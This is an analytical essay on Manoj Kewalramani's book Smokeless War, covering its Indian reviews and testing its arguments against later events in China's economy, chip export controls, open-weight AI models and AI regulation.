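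Kewalramani did not expect a complete economic break with China. The book uses surveys by American and European chambers of commerce to show that foreign firms were staying. On the podcast he cited a newer European survey, in which the share of companies considering relocation had fallen from 11% to 9%, the lowest on record. Raghavan takes him to suggest that countries and firms will reduce their dependence on China in critical supply chains, but doubts that this will last. He argues that most American companies had already said they would stay, that public memory is short, and that elected governments favour short-term economic gains. The two men disagree less than the review implies. Both think firms want to stay in China, and they differ mainly over whether governments will keep pushing firms to spread their risks.

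In 2023 Kewalramani told Landreth more bluntly that decoupling "makes no sense". He expected geopolitics to weigh more in business decisions, but he did not expect foreign investment in China to plummet overnight. Net inflows of foreign direct investment fell that year to about $33 billion, roughly 80% less than in 2022, according to China's balance-of-payments data. He had been too relaxed about investment, though the figure overstates how many companies were leaving, because higher American interest rates gave them a reason to move cash out.

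Kewalramani's own account of the crackdown should have made him more cautious. If Xi will give up profit and efficiency for power, then decoupling may happen even if it makes no commercial sense, and its commercial drawbacks are a weak reason to rule it out. Kewalramani came close to saying this in 2021, when he summed up Xi's attitude to the West as "you want to decouple? I've started decoupling."

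### Chips and the models that run on them

The separation has gone furthest in advanced chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it has revised the rules repeatedly since. Beijing has responded with its own restrictions. According to an article listed by the AI Now Institute, China's internet regulator barred companies in September 2025 from buying the H20, a chip that the American company Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The government badly needed computing power but turned some down to build up its own suppliers, as Kewalramani's account of self-reliance would lead one to expect.

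US export controls have hurt Chinese AI labs. Chan's testimony to a committee of the US Congress, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), identified limited access to chips and capital as constraints on the labs. Takshashila Institution's *Juggernaut or Embers of a Dying Fire* (2025) calls it a mistake to believe that China is close to technological self-sufficiency. The controls also have gaps. Washington's latest curbs affect Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, and the American analyst Ryan Fedasiuk links them to the countries' role as transshipment networks in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026).

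The phrase "circles of trust" doesn't fit all of this. Washington is restricting those four countries because it doesn't trust them to keep chips from China. India's position is more comfortable but not entirely secure. In November 2026 it joined the San Francisco Declaration, a US-led pact that covers semiconductors, minerals, energy and manufacturing (Outlook India, *India Joins US-Led San Francisco Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). This is the kind of grouping Kewalramani had described five years earlier. Yet that April his own institution, Takshashila, had complained in *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (2026) that India gains nothing from a world in which access to chips depends on the mood of the US administration.

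Neither China nor the G7 countries and their partners control the whole AI supply chain. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) compare the two sides at eight levels of the AI industry. They find China dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices, and ahead in energy. The G7 group dominates semiconductors, cloud computing and digital applications, and has a slight edge in communications networks. They rate the two sides as equal in AI models. Each side can therefore withhold something the other needs, which supports Kewalramani's view that a complete break would be ruinous and also explains why both keep preparing for a partial one.

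China may not be quite equal in AI models. *Let's make China work for us, securely*, an opinion piece in the Hindustan Times in July 2026, puts Chinese open-weight models about eight months behind the frontier, at a fraction of the cost. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run the model. One of them, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat a leading American model on some coding tests. The piece also argues that a Chinese model running on Indian hardware may leave India more sovereign than an American one it can reach only through the owner's servers.

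Downloadable Chinese models are a serious problem for circles of trust, because they separate who made a technology from who can switch it off. They also don't quite suit Xi's plan to make other countries depend on China, which can withhold its next model but can't take back one that people have already downloaded.

In *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, Kewalramani's colleagues Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) offer five reasons why Chinese firms do so, including low training costs, prestige abroad and the chance to undercut the revenue of American labs. Prestige is close to what the book calls discourse power. In July 2026, Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time, and 29 countries have agreed to a new World AI Cooperation Organisation. In *China Touts AI Clout, But Its Openness Won’t Last*, Kotasthane (2026) likens the organisation to the Belt and Road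 Initiative and doesn't expect the models to stay free indefinitely.

### Early rules and newer fears

Kewalramani gave his fullest later view of technology policy in the 2023 interview with Landreth. "For good or for bad", he said, the Chinese government had taken significant steps to regulate technology, while India had "a lot of catching up to do" on privacy, data and AI. Some of the Chinese rules had hurt consumer technology companies, but Beijing valued acting early because rules helped it maintain stability, monitor where companies invested and influence international standards. India has since caught up somewhat by passing a data protection law in August 2023.

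He also compared how the two countries pay for innovation. India had spent an average of about 0.7% of its GDP on research and development since the 1990s, while China was spending well over 2%. China's government had picked winners and losers in certain sectors, and it could risk being wrong because officials there face milder political consequences for wasted capital. This explains well how China can back so many risky technologies at once. It also helps explain the overcapacity and price wars that the Takshashila Institution paper describes, which result from wasted capital a few years later.

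Kewalramani has continued to write about economic ties with China. Takshashila Institution's *Our Research* lists his July 2026 East Asia Forum article, "India's investment reforms keep China at arm's length". Several of the institution's recent papers on Chinese AI are by his colleagues, and their conclusions shouldn't be attributed to him.

China's current five-year plan, released in March 2026, emphasizes using AI throughout the economy more than building the most advanced models, according to the German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push*. Choyleva (2026), in *China is betting on spreading AI faster than the US can contain*, thinks China can do both, and that for the rest of Asia wide use may matter more than having the smartest model. Arcesati, in *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, is more doubtful and warns that committing fully to AI doesn't guarantee success.

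Beijing has also become more worried about AI. At the Politburo session of April 2025, Xi called for new AI laws and risk monitoring. A Chinese draft regulation, listed by ETO, would require ethics reviews for AI technology that could endanger people or sway public opinion. In a speech on 8 July 2026, Xi called AI an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) interprets this as a shift from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong".

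Kewalramani was right that China had moved early to regulate, but it did so through separate rules for particular services, and Xi was still asking for new laws two years after the interview. The reasons Kewalramani gave in 2023 were about managing companies, society and foreign competitors. They probably still explain most of what Beijing does, but they leave out the possibility that the leadership also fears the technology itself.

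## How the book was received in India

*Smokeless War* came out when India's relations with China were bad. On 15 June 2020, Indian and Chinese soldiers had fought in the Galwan Valley, in the Himalayan region of Ladakh. Twenty Indian soldiers died, and China later acknowledged four deaths on its side. These were the first deaths on the Line of Actual Control, the disputed border, since 1975, according to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Kanti Bajpai discusses his new book on Grand Tamasha* (2021). Public opinion of China in India worsened, and the Indian government put more effort into the Quad, its grouping with the United States, Japan and Australia.

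In April and May 2021 a second wave of Covid-19 overwhelmed Indian hospitals. A social media account linked to the Party posted a picture that set a Chinese rocket launch beside Indian funeral pyres. The editor of the Global Times objected, and Chinese nationalists turned on him, as Kewalramani recounted on The Seen and the Unseen. Kewalramani had felt sympathy for the people of Wuhan in January 2020. The second wave turned it into something much stronger, because Indian hospitals now looked like the ones in the Chinese reports he had read before censors deleted them. He hoped the book conveyed some of this but doubted that it did.

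Indian publishers were bringing out many books on China, including *India's China Challenge* by the journalist Ananth Krishnan, *India Versus China* by the scholar Kanti Bajpai, and a book on the Tiananmen Square protests by the former diplomat Vijay Gokhale. The Diplomat's *No Dragons in the Title Please* (2021) warns against assuming that all the new books were attempts to cash in on the border clash in Galwan, since books take a long time to write. Kewalramani, for example, had finished the first chapter of *Smokeless War* before anyone died there.

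Few people in India were qualified to judge *Smokeless War*. Venkataraman (2021), in *Deciphering China*, calls China a topic in which India has "grossly underinvested" and thinks the 1962 border war still dominates Indian discussion of it. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* of Bajpai's book says the recent clashes have corrected this neglect. Joshi wrote that you could probably count India's serious China-watchers on the fingers of one hand, and included Kewalramani among them. None of the four reviewers of Kewalramani's book checked its reading of Chinese politics against another specialist's.

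### Four reviewers, four books

Joshi thought the book was really about the Party, and he found the title's promise of "geopolitical dominance" somewhat misleading. He compared it to an autopsy that shows how the Party's internal organs work and how they relate to its foreign policy. He valued the book's Chinese sources and its close attention to how Party and state institutions make decisions. His one firm complaint was the missing index, which he called "baffling". The complaint is fair, because the book has a great many references and readers have to search the text to find an official or a slogan.

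Venkataraman Ganesan reviewed the book for the website MyInd five days after publication. He read it, as the title suggests, as a book about discourse, an art he thinks the Party has practised in a more "sustained and sinister fashion" than anyone else. He found the writing compellingly lucid and the account of Xi's three critics chilling, and he made no criticisms. He quotes some good examples of how Beijing deflects criticism. For instance, a Chinese human rights society co-hosted an event at the UN Human Rights Council on racism in the United States while Beijing was defending its own record in Xinjiang and Hong Kong.

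Much of Ganesan's review goes beyond the book, and readers can easily confuse his arguments with Kewalramani's. He extends the idea of discourse to Pakistan's silence about the Uighurs and to the fall of Jack Ma, which he attributes to a speech Ma gave criticising China's financial system. That would mean the Ant share sale was halted to silence a critic, a narrower motive than either of those Kewalramani gave for the wider crackdown. Ganesan also wrongly describes Ren Zhiqiang as a former deputy commerce minister, a post that Ren's father held.

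Bhattacharjee, in the Business Standard, read the book as a war story. He began by wondering whether a world war was already under way without gunpowder, and he counted the Party's propaganda, its treatment of business leaders and its skirmish with India as part of the fighting. He called the book insightful and "a succinct study of how hostilities rise". He excused Kewalramani for not dwelling on accusations of biological warfare because he thought most of them were too recent. But the argument had begun in 2020, and the book covers the Trump administration's shifting claims. On the podcast, Kewalramani said that the office of the US Director of National Intelligence had stated that the virus was not man-made.

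P.S. Raghavan, a former chair of India's National Security Advisory Board, reviewed the book alongside Bajpai's for Outlook India. He argued at length with Bajpai over India's ties with Russia and over when a settlement with China had been most likely, but mostly summarised Kewalramani's book, writing that it "meticulously documents" how China's leadership was caught off guard and then recovered. He concluded that both books help Indians understand China's internal and external dynamics. He also wrote that about five million people had travelled abroad before the authorities restricted movement, but the mayor of Wuhan gave that figure for people who had left the city, most of whom stayed in China.

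Raghavan and Joshi differ on whether the pandemic had anything to do with Ladakh, which was probably the question that mattered most to Indian readers. In a passage on what China did abroad during the pandemic, Raghavan lists Ladakh, the South China Sea and the Taiwan Strait as places where it increased its pressure. Joshi finds it unclear whether Covid made China more assertive, and he mentions a Chinese claim that India engineered the Ladakh crisis while China was distracted. Joshi's caution seems right, since Kewalramani himself thinks Chinese foreign policy had been hardening for more than a decade, and that could explain a clash in 2020 without the pandemic.

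Joshi describes the book best of the four. *Manoj Kewalramani*, a later biography from ORCA, an Indian research group on China, presents it much as the USCC does, as a book about the response to Covid-19. Kewalramani thinks the Party's wish for discourse power is mainly defensive, which is hard to reconcile with the quest for dominance in the title. The title may just have suited the mood of Indian readers in the year after Galwan.

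The reviewers wrote little about technology. Raghavan mentions surveillance and the clever use of social media, Bhattacharjee and Ganesan mention the technology firms, and Joshi mentions none of these. AI does not come up in any of the four reviews. Reviewers leave out most of any book, so this is weak evidence about its contents, but AI also plays only a small part in the published excerpt. More surprisingly, all four reviews leave out fragmented authoritarianism, which is central to the book's account of Wuhan. Joshi comes closest when he praises the book's account of institutions.

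### Too soon or too late

Bhattacharjee's main reservation was that the events often felt "too far behind in the rear view mirror", although they were only months old. He blamed the speed of the news more than the author, and thought someone still had to set out what had happened in the right order.

Kewalramani had already answered this objection on the podcast in June, two months before the review. He said he was writing about history as it unfolded, so he could record it in vivid detail but couldn't know which way it would go, and that he had acknowledged this in the preface. He therefore wanted to give readers frameworks for analysing the next five to ten years. He hoped these would help them get past their first emotional reaction and understand events such as the public quarrel between American and Chinese officials in Alaska in March 2021, the sanctions over Xinjiang, or calls in India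 to ban Chinese goods.

It is a good answer, and Bhattacharjee's review supports it, since he uses the book's pages on inequality to explain a crackdown that mostly came after the book was published. But his explanation differs from Kewalramani's. A reader can learn from a framework which pressures to look for, but not which one moved Xi in a particular case. The first five of those years have now passed, and Kewalramani's account of how officials respond to punishment has held up better than his judgment of timing.

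### Advice for India

In the introduction to his IANS interview with Kewalramani, Makhijani said the book contains "forceful lessons for India". None of the four reviewers mentions such lessons, and the advice for India comes from Kewalramani's answers in the interview.

Kewalramani thinks values matter but need power behind them. A state strong enough to back a shared norm also gains authority from it, and he thinks China, having built up its capacity, is now seeking that authority. If India wants its own principles to count, it would have to build that capacity too.

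He said the Indian and Chinese economies were about the same size when their reforms began. China started about a decade before India's 1991 reforms and kept reforming, while India did so intermittently. The Chinese government also supported local businesses, helped exporters, built infrastructure and encouraged companies to turn research into products. Every step involved political fights and costs, but the leadership persisted. By 2021 China's economy was more than five times the size of India's.

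To close the gap, Kewalramani said, India should build its capacity, base its policies on economic freedom and avoid turning inward. He also complained that Indian politics is too often about past grievances, and said a country that wants to compete in this century should argue more about the future.

This history readily supports the case for growth, but the case for economic freedom is weaker, because much of what he praises in China was the work of an active government, and he doesn't try to separate the effect of freer markets from that of state support. The openness he recommends is also selective. On the podcast he wanted India to form circles of trust for critical technologies, and he said it had to settle its own rules on data before it could bargain with Western countries over theirs.

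Growth is slow, too, and India already has a dispute on its border. When Raghavan discussed Bajpai's book, he agreed that India must narrow the gap in power, but suggested that in the meantime it look for economic, regional or global issues on which it has an advantage or China has a lower "pain threshold".

### Amit Varma's Indian parallels

Kewalramani wrote the book partly to counter a common Indian claim that China is prosperous because it has no politics and India has too much. He told Varma that people who say this have the wrong definition of politics. Varma said the book offers frameworks for thinking about narrative and politics in general, and that much of it had made him think harder about India.

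He found parallels with India throughout the book. The Chinese Communist Party's suspicion of Western values reminded him of remarks he had heard from Narendra Modi's ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) and from a member of a rival party. Chinese nationalists accused the Wuhan diarist Fang Fang of seeking publicity, and Indians accused the journalist Barkha Dutt of preying on the dead when she showed funeral pyres. He said people in Uttar Pradesh weren't allowed to complain about missing oxygen cylinders. He also compared Modi taking credit for the end of the second Covid wave to a homeopath taking credit for curing a cold that would have cleared up anyway.

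Varma also suspected that many Indians would never blame the prime minister for anything, much as Chinese citizens direct their anger at local officials. Kewalramani had already mentioned polls in which Chinese people were much happier with the central government than with local governments, the reverse of the American pattern.

Kewalramani was more careful, saying of India's pandemic, "I've just lived it. I've not studied it." He did draw one parallel himself. Indians who criticised the government's response were told they were insulting the country's "corona warriors", its doctors and nurses, and he saw the same confusion in China's stories of heroism. He also agreed that nationalism gathers its own momentum in both countries. But he thought Indian press releases were far clearer than Chinese ones, and he pointed out that India, unlike China, had not punished officials for failing to contain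 outbreaks. India doesn't systematically demand that entrepreneurs be patriotic either, though some Indians would like it to.

Varma's comparisons work well for techniques, which any government can borrow, but less well for what happens to people who resist. On 30 April 2021 India's Supreme Court warned the states that it would treat a clampdown on citizens' appeals for oxygen as contempt of court, while people in Wuhan could not count on a court for such protection.

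The parallels also raise a problem for the book's argument, which neither man pursued. Kewalramani traces the Party's concern with its story to the fear that the whole system would fall with it. An Indian government has no such fear, yet by Varma's account it works on its story almost as hard. Fear of collapse may explain why the Party punishes its critics so severely, but politicians everywhere want to take credit and avoid blame.

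### After 2021

Indian media interviewed Kewalramani about the book more often than they reviewed it. The Hindu discussed it for 35 minutes on its books podcast, and the Takshashila Institution lists a video interview with ThePrint. On a Hindi podcast co-hosted by his colleague Pranay Kotasthane, he talked about Party factions and how to read propaganda, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Manoj Kewalramani appeared on Puliyabaazi Hindi podcast*. These conversations brought the book to more people, but colleagues and regular hosts are unlikely to be his toughest critics.

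Scholars seem to have taken little notice of the book, and no academic journal review or scholarly citation of it has come to light. When The Diplomat surveyed new Indian writing on India-China relations in December 2021, it mentioned *Smokeless War* but excluded it as a book on China "as such". The survey discussed five other books and called for a more realistic analysis of how India could avoid being overpowered economically, which Kewalramani had not set out to provide.

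Smokeless War is now mentioned mainly in Kewalramani's biographical notes. By June 2024, when the USCC published one of these notes, he was a non-resident associate of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and had spent three months as a visiting fellow at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore. The book may have helped him get these posts, but his newsletter on the People's Daily probably helped more, because foreign specialists could use it every day.
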